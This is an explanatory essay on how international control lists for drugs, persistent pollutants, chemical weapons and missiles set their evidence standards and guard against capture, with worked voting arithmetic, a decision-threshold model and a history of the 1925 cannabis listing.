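# How evidence standards for international control lists are set and protected from capture

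## How an item gets listed, from proposal to vote

A control list is attached to a treaty and names the items, such as drugs, pollutants or weapon chemicals, to which the treaty's rules apply. The rules themselves are in the body of the treaty and cover who needs a licence, what governments must report, and what nobody may make or sell. Treaty lawyers usually call the list a schedule, and one treaty often has several schedules of different strictness. Listing is the formal decision to put a named item on a schedule, which brings it under control.

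Governments keep the list apart from the rules because new substances appear much faster than new treaties. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, took thirteen years to negotiate. Boister recounts in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that work began in 1948, went through three drafts and ended at a conference of 73 states in New York in 1961. A growing number of synthetic drugs escaped control under the older treaties until governments agreed a separate protocol in 1948. The 1961 convention has four schedules, and a vote can add or remove a substance without amending the treaty.

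Isotonitazepyne, a synthetic opioid, first appeared in reports to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in 2023. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee assessed it in October 2025, governments voted to control it in March 2026, and the controls took effect on 29 May, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

States get this speed by delegating power. A state that joined the treaty in the 1960s takes on new duties each time the list grows, without ratifying anything further. Most list-based treaties therefore split the work between two bodies. An expert committee of scientists assesses the item and recommends whether to list it, and a deciding body of governments accepts or rejects the recommendation.

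Both bodies are worth influencing. Capture occurs when a standard or decision that should rest on evidence about a substance is bent to serve a group with a stake in the result. That group may be a producer that wants its product left alone, a ministry that wants wider powers, or a campaign for or against control. Such stakes shaped the 1961 negotiations. Boister describes opium-growing states, led by India, Turkey, Pakistan and Burma, that wanted weak controls on crops and restrictions on synthetic drugs. Industrial states such as Switzerland, the United Kingdom and West Germany opposed restrictions on the drugs they manufactured. A "strict control" group, which included the United States, France and Sweden, had no direct economic interest in the trade and pressed for tight limits. This bargaining was not capture, because governments may negotiate a treaty as they like.

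### The drug procedure, step by step

Three treaties govern drugs. The 1961 convention covers substances that act like opium, cocaine or cannabis, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers others, such as amphetamines and tranquillisers. A 1988 convention covers precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make drugs. WHO does the scientific assessment for the first two treaties, and the International Narcotics Control Board, a separate UN body, assesses precursors. UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) is the plainest official guide to how these procedures work together.

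A listing starts with a notice to the UN Secretary-General. Under the 1961 and 1971 conventions, only WHO or a state that belongs to the treaty can send one, so a company or a campaign has to persuade one of them to act. The notice gives the substance's name, chemical formula and supporting material such as statistics, research results or clinical data. The Secretary-General passes it to all the parties, to WHO if a state sent it, and to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the body of 53 member governments that decides on the listing.

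Assessment takes months, and a dangerous drug can spread in the meantime. The drug treaties therefore allow provisional listing, which is temporary control during the full assessment. Under the 1961 convention, the commission may require every party to apply the Schedule I controls to a new substance at once. This requirement lasts until the commission makes its final decision, with no other time limit. Under the 1971 convention, each party must consider applying controls early if the notice indicates that the substance belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, but the commission cannot require it to apply them.

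**Scientific review.** WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence has no standing membership. According to WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025), the Director-General picks participants for each meeting from WHO's panels of advisers, and they serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The committee usually meets in October.

Much of the work happens before the experts sit down. In draft guidelines for the review, WHO (2009) distinguished a short pre-review, in which the committee asks only whether the information justifies going further, from a critical review, which can end in a recommendation. WHO's Executive Board approved the revised guidance in 2010, as Poovendran (2022) noted in slides on the procedure. Four things can set off a critical review:

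- a notification from a state;
- a request from the commission;
- a pre-review that finds enough to go on;
- information that someone is secretly making an especially dangerous substance with no recognised medical use.

WHO's staff then send a questionnaire to health ministries and compile a report under eighteen headings, including chemistry, toxicology, medical use, industrial use and illicit traffic. Two experts from WHO's advisory panels check the draft, including the strength of its evidence, and the committee's members receive the report at least thirty days before they meet. At the meeting, they compare the substance with the treaty's listing criteria, which mainly concern abuse, harm and medical usefulness. Under the guidelines, they deliberate mainly on the papers the staff prepare, so what the staff include matters a good deal.

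The meeting is closed, but outsiders can submit a written statement or request one of a limited number of speaking slots at a public session, which in 2026 fell on 19 October, the committee's opening day (WHO, *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence*, 2026). The agenda for that week had five new substances for critical review and two medicines for preliminary review (UNODC, 2026). The committee advises the Director-General, who sends the formal recommendation to the United Nations.

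Governments can comment when the notification arrives and again after WHO makes its recommendation. The commission's secretariat combines the notification, WHO's assessment and information from governments in a single note for the meeting.

Some governments also agree beforehand how to vote. Before the March 2026 session, a working party of EU member states examined a common position in mid-January and endorsed it in early February, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2026). But governments can break such agreements, as Hungary did in 2020 when it voted against two WHO recommendations on cannabis despite the EU's agreed position. A new Hungarian government disavowed those votes in December 2026, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development* (2026), an article on the reform site StoptheDrugWar.org.

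A WHO official introduces each substance, and the commission's 53 members then raise their country signs to vote for or against, or to abstain. The vote can involve little debate, as an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows. In March 2026 the commission voted on three substances in a row. The first passed by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining, and the other two by 49 to none. Before each vote the chair asked whether members were ready to proceed, and nobody asked to discuss the evidence. The only interruption from the floor came when Mexico's delegate pointed out that the reader of the names had skipped Côte d'Ivoire.

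Any party to the treaty may appeal a listing to the UN Economic and Social Council, another body of governments. The Council can confirm, alter or reverse the commission's decision, which stays in force during the review.

### What the commission may do with a recommendation

The steps are nearly the same under the 1961 and 1971 conventions, but the commission's powers differ, so the outcome for a drug can depend on which treaty it comes under.

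| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's options | Accept or reject WHO's recommendation | List, refuse to list, or choose another schedule, even against the recommendation |
| Votes needed | More for than against | 36 of the 53 members |
| Effect of abstaining | None | Same as a vote against |
| Controls begin | When a party receives the decision | 180 days after the decision goes out |
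| Opt-out from one listing | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |
| Time to appeal | 90 days | 180 days |

Suppose WHO recommends listing a new drug, and 30 members vote for, 15 against and 8 abstain. Under the 1961 convention, abstentions do not count, so the drug needs 23 of the remaining 45 votes and is listed. Under the 1971 convention, the motion needs the votes of at least two thirds of all 53 members, present or not. That is 36 votes, so the motion fails.

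Eighteen governments can therefore block a listing under the 1971 convention just by abstaining or staying away. In March 2026 four of the 53 members cast no recorded vote, which made no difference at 49 to none but would in a close contest. Under the 1961 convention the risk is instead that a minority of members can list a drug, because a bare majority of those voting is enough. A vote of 20 for and 19 against, with 14 abstaining, would put a drug under worldwide control.

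That low bar is easier to defend because, under the 1961 convention, the commission cannot list a drug without a WHO recommendation or choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommended. The one exception noted in WHO's guidelines is that the commission may choose Schedule I alone if WHO recommends both Schedule I and Schedule IV, which adds stricter measures to those of Schedule I. A majority of governments that wants to ban a drug for political reasons therefore needs a recommendation from WHO's scientists first.

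But this also means that governments can vote on a change only if WHO recommends one. In March 2026, for example, the commission took no vote on coca leaf because WHO (2026) had advised keeping it in Schedule I. A group that wants to preserve a substance's current status, whatever it is, therefore needs to persuade only one committee rather than the 53 governments.

The commission's use of its power to reject is also hard to check. According to WHO's guidelines, governments should in principle accept WHO's medical findings and base a refusal on other grounds, such as administrative or social ones. But members vote by show of hands and do not have to explain their votes, so a government can vote against a listing to protect an exporter without saying so.

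The 1961 convention allows appeals against decisions that amend a schedule. A refusal to list amends nothing, so on the plain wording it seems to fall outside the appeal. If that reading is right, an appeal can correct a listing that goes too far but not a refusal to list a substance that should have been listed.

In 1971 governments kept more of the decision for themselves. Under the treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1993), WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so delegates may not substitute their own toxicology for WHO's. But they may weigh "economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors" that they think relevant. A government may therefore accept the entire medical assessment and still vote no because control would cost its pharmaceutical industry too much. UNODC's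 guide adds that the commission may not act arbitrarily, but this is a weak safeguard because the permitted reasons include unspecified "other factors".

The 36-vote requirement offsets some of this freedom, at least in one direction. Any group that wants to add a drug on weak grounds, or move it to a stricter schedule, has to carry two thirds of the commission. The same hurdle protects a producer that wants a drug left off. I would expect, in other words, that

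 the rule favours whoever is content with the list as it stands.

Under the 1971 convention, a state that loses the vote can also give written notice within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It must state its reasons and still carry out a minimum set of duties, such as licensing manufacturers. This makes being outvoted less burdensome, but it leaves controls uneven from one country to the next.

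Under both conventions, the commission generally lists substances one at a time, which leaves a gap because a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell the result as something new. After the March 2026 votes, China's delegate told the commission that China had already put two whole families under control: synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes, which include isotonitazepyne. Listing a family closes the gap faster, but it also brings in substances that nobody has tested.

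### Persistent pollutants

The 2001 Stockholm Convention covers chemicals that last for years in the environment, build up in living things and travel far from where they were used. It has 186 parties. Its three lists, called annexes, are for chemicals to eliminate, chemicals to restrict and chemicals that industry releases unintentionally. Governments nominate the 31 members of its expert committee by region, whereas WHO's Director-General chooses the drug experts.

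The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) describes a three-stage review. The committee first screens the chemical for persistence, build-up in organisms, long-range transport and harmful effects. It then draws up a risk profile to judge whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. It considers the social and economic consequences of control only in the last stage, and then recommends a listing, with or without exemptions (uses that remain allowed). The Conference of the Parties, in which every member government has a seat, makes the decision. It seeks consensus but can decide by a three-quarters vote if that fails.

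Cost comes last because a manufacturer's losses have no bearing on whether a chemical persists in Arctic seals, and this order keeps the two arguments apart. The process is slow, however. The pesticide chlorpyrifos passed the screening in January 2022, but the committee put off its risk profile that September because some members doubted the severity of the effects. The committee adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024. The conference listed chlorpyrifos in 2025.

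A proposal can also stall at any stage. At its autumn 2025 meeting, the committee deferred a decision on a group of brominated dioxins after members from India, China and the Maldives objected that the evidence did not convince them. The committee can proceed without unanimity, as it did when it moved the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages by majority vote. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such objections come from scientific caution or a government's interests, particularly when governments have nominated the experts.

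The conference has listed all 22 pollutants that the committee has recommended, but those who cannot keep a chemical off the list may still get their own use of it exempted. In 2025 governments listed three chemicals and added exemptions that the committee had not recommended. They also reopened an earlier listing, of the plastic additive UV-328, to add an exemption. The committee's chair said parties were entitled to ask for exemptions, but noted that the committee had had little time to review all the uses. IPEN, a network of campaign groups against toxic pollution, complained that governments had added many of them "just in case". The Finnish member said some were added because countries had examined their own uses too late, or because sectors such as defence had not supplied the information. Whatever the reason, the exempted uses did not go through the same review as the rest of the listing.

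An amendment that lists a new item binds most parties automatically after a set period, but some can opt out, and others declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they accepted it.

### Chemical weapons

By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Its three schedules mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, and how closely inspectors watch them.

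A state that wants to change the schedules sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspection body. The Director-General evaluates the consequences within 60 days, and the Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, then recommends adoption or rejection. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved without a vote of the full membership. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties, which seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

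Governments first changed the schedules in this way after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not cover. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1, the strictest. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, proposed its own additions. In November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised Russian one, both by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

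The Director-General can consult a scientific advisory board, but neither that board nor any independent scientific committee has to approve such a change. A state's right to force the question into the full conference protects it from a politically motivated listing. Other states are protected because a single objector cannot veto the result there. This procedure suits a field in which governments are the most likely makers of what is being controlled. It also leaves governments largely in control of the evidence, since the states that know most about a nerve agent are those that have made or studied it, and they choose how much to disclose. The 2019 outcome is equally consistent with both proposals being technically sound and with each side accepting the other's additions to obtain its own.

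## Choosing what must be proved, how firmly, and by whom

The votes described so far all depend on a treaty's listing criteria, the written conditions that an item must meet. The people who draft these criteria settle many later decisions in advance. The pesticide chlorpyrifos, for example, would probably have failed the Stockholm Convention's test if it had used only numerical limits. It passed because the drafters had included clauses that allow for judgement.

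### Likeness or harm

A drafter can require proof that a new item resembles those already on the list, or proof that it does harm. The 1961 drug convention relies on resemblance. As UNODC summarises the rule in Article 3, WHO recommends a substance for Schedule I or II if its liability to abuse and its ill effects are similar to those of drugs already there, or if it can be converted into a drug. WHO does not have to show that people are misusing the substance or that misuse has damaged public health. The conversion rule can apply to a plant or chemical that is harmless in itself.

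This kind of test is quick and needs little data. Laboratory work can show that a new opioid acts like morphine long before anyone has counted the people it has harmed.

Listing drugs because they resemble ones already listed also passes on old mistakes. Suppose governments list drug A because an early study exaggerated its dangers. Experts then review drug B, correctly find that it acts much like A, and recommend listing it. Drug C resembles B, so it is listed too. Every listing is wrong, even though nobody has made a new mistake. The added listings don't strengthen the case against A, since they all rest on the same evidence. Only a fresh review of A can correct the error. The opposite mistake spreads too, because when governments wrongly leave a dangerous drug off the list, experts have no listed drug to compare its relatives with.

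International control of the drugs that serve as comparators under the 1961 convention began well before it. *Regime change* (Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2012) traces control of cannabis to a 1925 convention and the sorting of drugs into groups to a 1931 convention. Government representatives sorted the drugs by how addictive they believed each one was, with advice from doctors, researchers and pharmaceutical companies. The 1961 convention kept many features of these treaties. Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, who favour reform, want governments to correct what they regard as past errors in the schedules. Whether or not the old listings were right, the likeness test provides no way to check them.

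Ten years later governments added a question about harm. Under Article 2(4) of the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), WHO must first find one of two things about a substance:

- it can produce dependence, and it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system so as to cause hallucinations or disturb movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood;
- it can produce "similar abuse and similar ill effects" to a substance already in one of the four schedules.

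In either case, WHO must also find "sufficient evidence that the substance is being or is likely to be abused". The abuse must amount to a public health and social problem that warrants international control. WHO then reports how serious the problem is and how useful the substance is in medicine.

The extra condition should stop some mistakes from being repeated, because a substance that merely resembles a wrongly listed drug still needs its own evidence of a problem. However, "likely to be abused" is a forecast, and an expert can support it by pointing to the resemblance again. The article also doesn't define "sufficient", so two honest committees could read the same file and disagree about whether it meets the condition.

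### A number or a judgement

Numbers are one way to remove that vagueness. Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, has figures for three of its four criteria, but none for harmful effects. It measures persistence by half-life, the time it takes for half of the chemical to disappear. It measures build-up in living things by the bioconcentration factor, which compares the chemical's concentration in an aquatic animal with that in the surrounding water. It measures long-range transport by half-life in air, for chemicals that travel mainly that way.

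The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile for chlorpyrifos* (2023) has the data needed to run this pesticide through the test.

| Property | Annex D figure | Chlorpyrifos | Beyond the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | 75 days in seawater at 8 °C | Yes, in cold seawater |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | 6 to 224 days in laboratory studies; 175 to 1,576 days at termite-control doses | In some soils |
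| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Up to 171 days, for water and sediment together | No |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000 | Mostly 1,000 to 2,000 in fish; 6,918 in zebrafish embryos | Only in early life stages |
| Half-life in air | Over 2 days | 1.4 to 14 hours | No |

Annex D has a fallback test for whether a chemical builds up in living things, based on the ratio of its concentration in a fatty solvent to its concentration in water. The logarithm of that ratio must exceed 5, and values for chlorpyrifos range from 4.7 to 5.2. But the test applies only where nobody has measured the bioconcentration factor, and many researchers have measured it for chlorpyrifos. Two studies of Arctic food chains also found that its concentration falls from prey to predator.

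A committee bound by the figures could have accepted persistence, since one of the three half-lives is enough. It would have struggled to accept build-up, and the half-life in air misses the threshold by a wide margin. The proposal survived because Annex D pairs each figure with alternatives, and a chemical can meet a criterion through any of them.

A chemical can also meet the persistence criterion if evidence shows it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent to justify its consideration". The committee concluded that chlorpyrifos met this test in some environments. For build-up, the *Chlorpyrifos draft risk profile* explicitly relied on a clause that accepts "other reasons for concern", including high toxicity. Oddly, this reading means that the same evidence can meet two criteria when a chemical is very poisonous, because toxicity already counts under harmful effects. The four conditions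 are then effectively three.

The case on transport is much stronger. Models predicted that chlorpyrifos vapour would travel only 106 to 276 kilometres. Yet in an ice core from the Arctic island group of Svalbard, researchers found that chlorpyrifos made up about 34% of all the pesticide. Others have found it in caribou, polar bears and Antarctic air. One likely explanation is that chlorpyrifos breaks down much more slowly when it sticks to airborne particles. The numerical criterion was a poor guide here, and the alternative, which accepts measurements from remote places, corrected the error.

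The January 2022 screening debate on chlorpyrifos shows how the two kinds of wording divide a committee. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *17th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) reports that China's member said the chemical did not appear to meet the criteria for persistence and build-up, and that India's member pointed to its short life in air. China and India are thought to be the largest producers, so both countries had a stake, but their members had the air and fish figures right. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, replied that the text separates the tests for transport with "or", so a chemical need not pass them all.

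An American observer worried that adjusting the figures would set a precedent, but one already existed. The Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, reminded members that they had accepted another pesticide, dicofol, as persistent on evidence from cold regions alone. Because each generous reading supports the next, members come to judge new cases by their likeness to earlier ones.

Figures are easier for outsiders to check. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's screening tool for hazardous pesticides, the *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, includes only persistence and build-up because the other two criteria are partly subjective. A producer or campaigner who disputes a half-life has to produce a better measurement, whereas one who disputes "sufficiently persistent" needs only a different opinion. But a figure also locks in the concerns negotiators had when they chose it, and a harmful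 item can fall just short of it.

Missile controls show where such a figure can come from. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, with no treaty behind it, among 35 governments that restrict their missile exports. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) is a first-hand account of the negotiations among seven industrial states between 1982 and 1987.

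Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes Speier, one of the American negotiators, on the reasons for both numbers. The 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly simple nuclear weapon, and the 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought nuclear war likely. Both numbers are proxies for a danger that an export official cannot measure directly, as a compute threshold would be for the danger of an AI model.

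A stand-in measure works only as long as the danger it represents does not change. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons. As Ozga (1994) pointed out, such warheads fit on small rockets well below both the range and payload limits. In 1992 and 1993 the member governments therefore supplemented the numerical limits with a presumption against exporting any missile, whatever its size, that the exporting government judged to be intended for weapons of mass destruction. They also required a licence for all missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more, whatever the payload.

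The limits now also cover things the negotiators did not have in mind. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, the American official Christopher Ford argued in 2020 that the benchmark had become outdated because modern drones meet it.

Even a numerical limit needs a rule for how to measure it. Bowen (1997) gives the Soviet Scud-B missile a range of 280 kilometres, which would be just too short for the rule to cover, while Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, counts Scuds as covered. Both can be right, because the Scud-B's usual warhead weighs about twice the 500 kilograms in the rule, and a missile flies farther with a lighter load.

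Even with numerical thresholds, the negotiators still argued by analogy. A fighter aircraft can carry the same bomb as far as a missile can, but the regime excludes manned aircraft. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* explains that American policy had come to treat missiles like the nuclear weapons they might carry rather than like other conventional arms. That choice determined which machines the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometer thresholds would apply to.

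### Who has to produce the evidence

The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. Annex D places it on the government proposing a chemical. That government must supply data on every criterion and explain why the chemical needs global action. It may draw on expertise "from any source", so campaigners and companies can both help write the case.

The standard of evidence rises between screening and the risk profile. At screening, monitoring data need only show that long-range transport "may have occurred", and toxicity data need only "indicate the potential for damage". The risk profile must show that significant harm is likely, a requirement that held up chlorpyrifos in September 2022.

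Article 8 of the convention contains a precaution clause, under which a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from going forward. The proposer still has the burden of proof, and the clause does not define how much evidence is enough.

The committee relied on it for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant. By January 2021 everyone agreed that the chemical persisted in the environment, built up in living things and travelled long distances, but IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported a deadlock over whether it was harmful. Some members wanted more data, while others wanted to judge by the weight of the existing evidence.

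A year later the committee considered a draft decision to defer the matter again. The Norwegian member, Christina Tolfsen, objected that colleagues were demanding more data on harm than they had demanded on the other criteria, and submitted a text that cited precaution. British scientists were running a long-term toxicity test on fish, with first results due that June. The Japanese and Danish members preferred to wait for those results, but the chair noted that a deferral would push the conference's decision from 2023 to 2025.

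Japan's member asked what would happen if the new data showed no harm, but no answer appears in the Bulletin. The committee then went ahead, with the Austrian and Danish members' reservations on record. In its decision, it acknowledged that the toxicity data were limited but found significant harm likely. These findings are hard to reconcile unless "likely" meant something weaker than usual. However, the committee also asked a working group to look for further evidence and revise the risk profile if necessary.

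At the same meeting, the clause served a different purpose, letting members agree to proceed without agreeing on the evidence. China's member wanted to defer UV-328, a plastic additive, for lack of toxicity data, and then offered a reference to precaution as a compromise. Several European members accepted it but insisted that they saw no uncertainty that called for it. Later readers of the profile cannot tell from the reference alone how doubtful the committee was.

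The committee waited an extra year on chlorpyrifos, and new data became available in that time. Canadian monitoring results compiled for the risk profile showed the pesticide in 18% of 200 ringed seals and 14% of 186 lake trout. The scientists who compiled the results described the contamination as widespread but very low-level, and did not assess whether it was dangerous.

The larger data set was uneven in quality. Its highest average is for the Arctic grayling, a fish in which the laboratories never detected chlorpyrifos. The analysts had counted each non-detection as half the smallest amount the instrument could detect, which, with few fish and a high detection limit, produced the largest figure. The adopted profile reports that average without comment, although the table beside it gives the detection rate as zero.

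Missile exporters work under the reverse burden. Above the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre limits, there is a presumption of denial unless somebody makes a convincing case for the sale. Below them, the case has to be made against the sale, because the exporting government needs "persuasive information" about the buyer's intentions before the same presumption applies.

The 1971 drug convention has a subtler imbalance. A government or WHO can start a listing with information that in its opinion "may require" control. To move a substance to another schedule or remove it, it needs information "justifying" the change. The procedure afterwards is much the same, but on the wording, a case for release needs something closer to proof to begin than a case for control, which needs only suspicion.

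The burden of proof is also harder to meet for a party that lacks access to the facts. Companies often hold the best studies of their own products, so if the proposer bears the burden, a company can gain by withholding them. The chlorpyrifos review avoided the worst of this problem because it could use company studies done for national registration, which the European Union's assessment report had already summarised. An international committee that leaves the burden on the proposer may therefore depend on national laws that place it on the producer. If no national regulator has examined a product, the committee has no such studies to use.

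### How probable harm has to be

Words such as "sufficient" and "likely" leave open how probable harm must be before governments should act. Simple decision theory gives an answer if somebody puts a value on the two possible mistakes, which are acting unnecessarily and failing to act when action is needed.

Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful. Let *L* be the loss if it is harmful and governments leave it off the list, and *C* the cost if it is harmless and they list it. Leaving it off has an expected loss of *pL*. Listing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Listing is the better bet when

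*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the item is a new synthetic opioid with no medical use, and a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a needless ban. Then *L* = 9*C*, and the threshold is *C*/10*C*, or 10%. Now suppose the item is a cheap painkiller that many hospitals rely on, and a needless ban would be three times as bad as a missed danger. Then *C* = 3*L*, and the threshold is 3*L*/4*L*, or 75%.

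If the estimated probability of harm is 30% in both cases, governments should list the opioid but not the painkiller. For the opioid, the expected loss is 2.7*C* if governments leave it off the list and 0.7*C* if they list it. For the painkiller, the expected loss is 0.3*L* if they leave it off and 2.1*L* if they list it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so whoever states those two values sets it. In the opioid example, if the maker persuades governments that a ban would cost three times as much as they thought, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. If campaigners persuade them that the danger is three times as great, it falls to about 4%. An item with a 15% probability of harm would fall below the threshold in the first case, even though the evidence about the item had not changed.

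Standards expressed in words also imply a ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes. Requiring that harm be more likely than not treats a needless listing and a missed danger as equally bad, while requiring 95% certainty treats the needless listing as nineteen times worse. When the committee debated Dechlorane Plus, Ecuador's member said the studies proved toxicity beyond reasonable doubt, while others were satisfied with indications of concern. They may have disagreed more about how much certainty to require than about the chemical itself.

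Treaties divide the estimates among different bodies. Under the 1971 convention, WHO estimates the danger and the commission weighs the wider costs. The Stockholm Convention's experts leave cost to the last stage, so when they decide whether global action is warranted, they must apply a threshold without knowing the cost, one of the two values that determine it. In the case of Dechlorane Plus, India's member asked on behalf of developing countries for cost to be considered earlier.

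One limit of the rule is that it assumes listing prevents the whole loss. If controls prevent only a share *e* of it, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *eL*). With *L* = 9*C* and controls that prevent half the loss, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. For example, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) list chlorpyrifos but allow countries that register for an exemption to keep using it against named pests on 18 crops, and against locusts, leaf-cutting ants and cattle ticks. These countries may also use it against termites in the foundations of buildings, and termite control is the use in which it lasted longest in soil. Most governments that do not want to be bound by the listing have until 16 December 2026 to opt out.

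The rule also leaves out the harm from a correct listing, which may deprive patients of a useful medicine even if it really is addictive. If listing does the same harm whether or not the drug is addictive, governments should list only when *pL* exceeds *C*. For the opioid, this raises the threshold only from 10% to 11%. For the painkiller, no probability is high enough, because even if the harm from leaving it unlisted were certain, it would be smaller than the harm from the ban.

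The formula leaves out a third option, which is to wait for more evidence. If a study would settle the question for the opioid at 30%, listing now has an expected loss of 0.7*C*. Waiting has an expected loss of 2.7*C* multiplied by the share of the harm that would occur before the results arrive, so it is better if that share is below about a quarter. By this reasoning, it was probably worth waiting a few months for the first British fish results, but the committee's calendar would have extended the wait to two years. A provisional listing can reduce the harm during the wait, provided that governments lift it when the results are reassuring.

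They may not, and *C* depends heavily on how long a mistake lasts. Suppose the 10% threshold assumed that governments would correct a needless listing within two years. If they took forty, the same annual cost could add up to twenty times as much, and the threshold could rise as high as 69%. A likeness test raises *C* further, because one mistaken listing leads to others. Some omissions have equally lasting effects. A pesticide can't be removed from the bottom of an Arctic lake, so for persistent chemicals *L* also grows with every year of delay.

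## Recognising a listing pushed through on thin data

Cannabis came under international control at a conference that governments had called to discuss other drugs. The Second Opium Conference opened in Geneva in November 1924 under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to limit the trade in opium, coca and the drugs made from them. By the time delegates signed the resulting treaty, the *International Opium Convention*, on 19 February 1925, it also covered Indian hemp, then the usual official name for cannabis.

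An inquiry into hemp was already under way. In 1923 South Africa, which had banned cannabis the year before, asked the League of Nations to treat it as a habit-forming drug. The League's advisory committee on drugs took up the request in August 1924. According to the League's *Report to the Council on the Work of the Sixth Session* (1924), the committee wanted governments to send information on production, use and trade before it considered the matter, which it planned to do at its 1925 session. At the same meeting it drew up measures for the Geneva conference on opium, coca leaves, morphine, heroin and cocaine, and left hemp out. The request for information went to governments in November, the month the conference opened, according to *The Rise and Decline of Cannabis Prohibition*, a history by the Transnational Institute, a research group that favours reform of the drug treaties.

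Soon after the opening, Egypt's chief delegate, Mohamed El Guindy, proposed adding hashish, the resin of the plant, which he called "at least as harmful as opium, if not more so". He then circulated a memorandum, *Mémoire sur le hachiche*, in which he wrote that he saw no reason to postpone the question until 1925, given that so many countries were asking for action. He had clearly lobbied other delegates beforehand, because he thanked those who had already promised him their support.

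### The Egyptian evidence

El Guindy based part of his case on smuggling. Egyptian customs officers had seized about 2,710 kilograms of hashish in 1919, 173 in 1922 and 3,262 in 1924, while the country's medical needs hardly ever exceeded 30 kilograms a year. These figures show a large illicit trade, but they don't show whether hashish harms its users. The rise after 1922 could be due to better policing as easily as to more smuggling.

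El Guindy conceded that an occasional small dose was perhaps not immediately dangerous. But he warned that users formed a habit they could rarely break, and that chronic use weakened the mind and ended in madness. His sources for the symptoms were French medical works dating from 1845 to 1909.

He gave no source for his most striking claim, that hashish caused 30 to 60 per cent of insanity in Egypt. To support it, he said that three times as many men as women were insane there and that men used far more hashish, whereas in Europe the insane were more often women.

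The range needs checking because accounts of it differ. The fullest English account of the debate is *Opium as an International Problem* by Willoughby (1925), an American political scientist who advised the Chinese delegation. An online transcription of the book gives the range as 3 to 60 per cent, which would make El Guindy look much more tentative than he was. His own memorandum, in the conference papers, gives 30 to 60, as does the Transnational Institute's quotation from the speech. The transcription is also misleading on the seizures. The French memorandum uses commas as decimal points, so an English reader of the transcription would think customs officers had seized more than three million kilograms in 1924.

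In *From first bud, drug ban was a real hash*, the historian James Mills (2003) traced the insanity figures to the statistics of John Warnock, a British official who ran Egypt's asylums for 28 years from 1895. Within ten months of arriving, Warnock attributed the illness of 41% of his male patients to hashish, alone or combined with alcohol. Finding the cause of an illness depends on learning the patient's history, but Warnock admitted that his Arabic was only good enough to make his wants known and give orders. He also conceded that only "a comparatively few" hashish smokers suffered serious effects.

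Later records from the Abbasiya asylum in Cairo, the larger of Egypt's two mental hospitals, show a much smaller share of cases attributed to hashish. The Transnational Institute points out that the asylum admitted 715 patients in 1920–21 and attributed 19 cases (2.7%) to hashish and 48 to alcohol. Even if all 19 were men and men made up only half of admissions, the share among men would be about 5%. Warnock was still in charge of the asylums at the time. A fall from 41% to 5% is hard to explain by a change in Egyptian habits alone, and suggests that the figure depended heavily on how doctors chose to fill in the column for causes.

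### Why the asylum figures could not prove the point

Suppose an asylum takes its patients from a population of 100,000 men, half of whom use hashish. Each year one man in a thousand becomes insane, whether he uses the drug or not. The asylum then admits 50 users and 50 non-users, so half of its male patients are users even though the drug caused none of the cases. A doctor who enters hashish as the cause whenever a patient has used it will report that it causes 50% of male insanity, which is well inside El Guindy's range.

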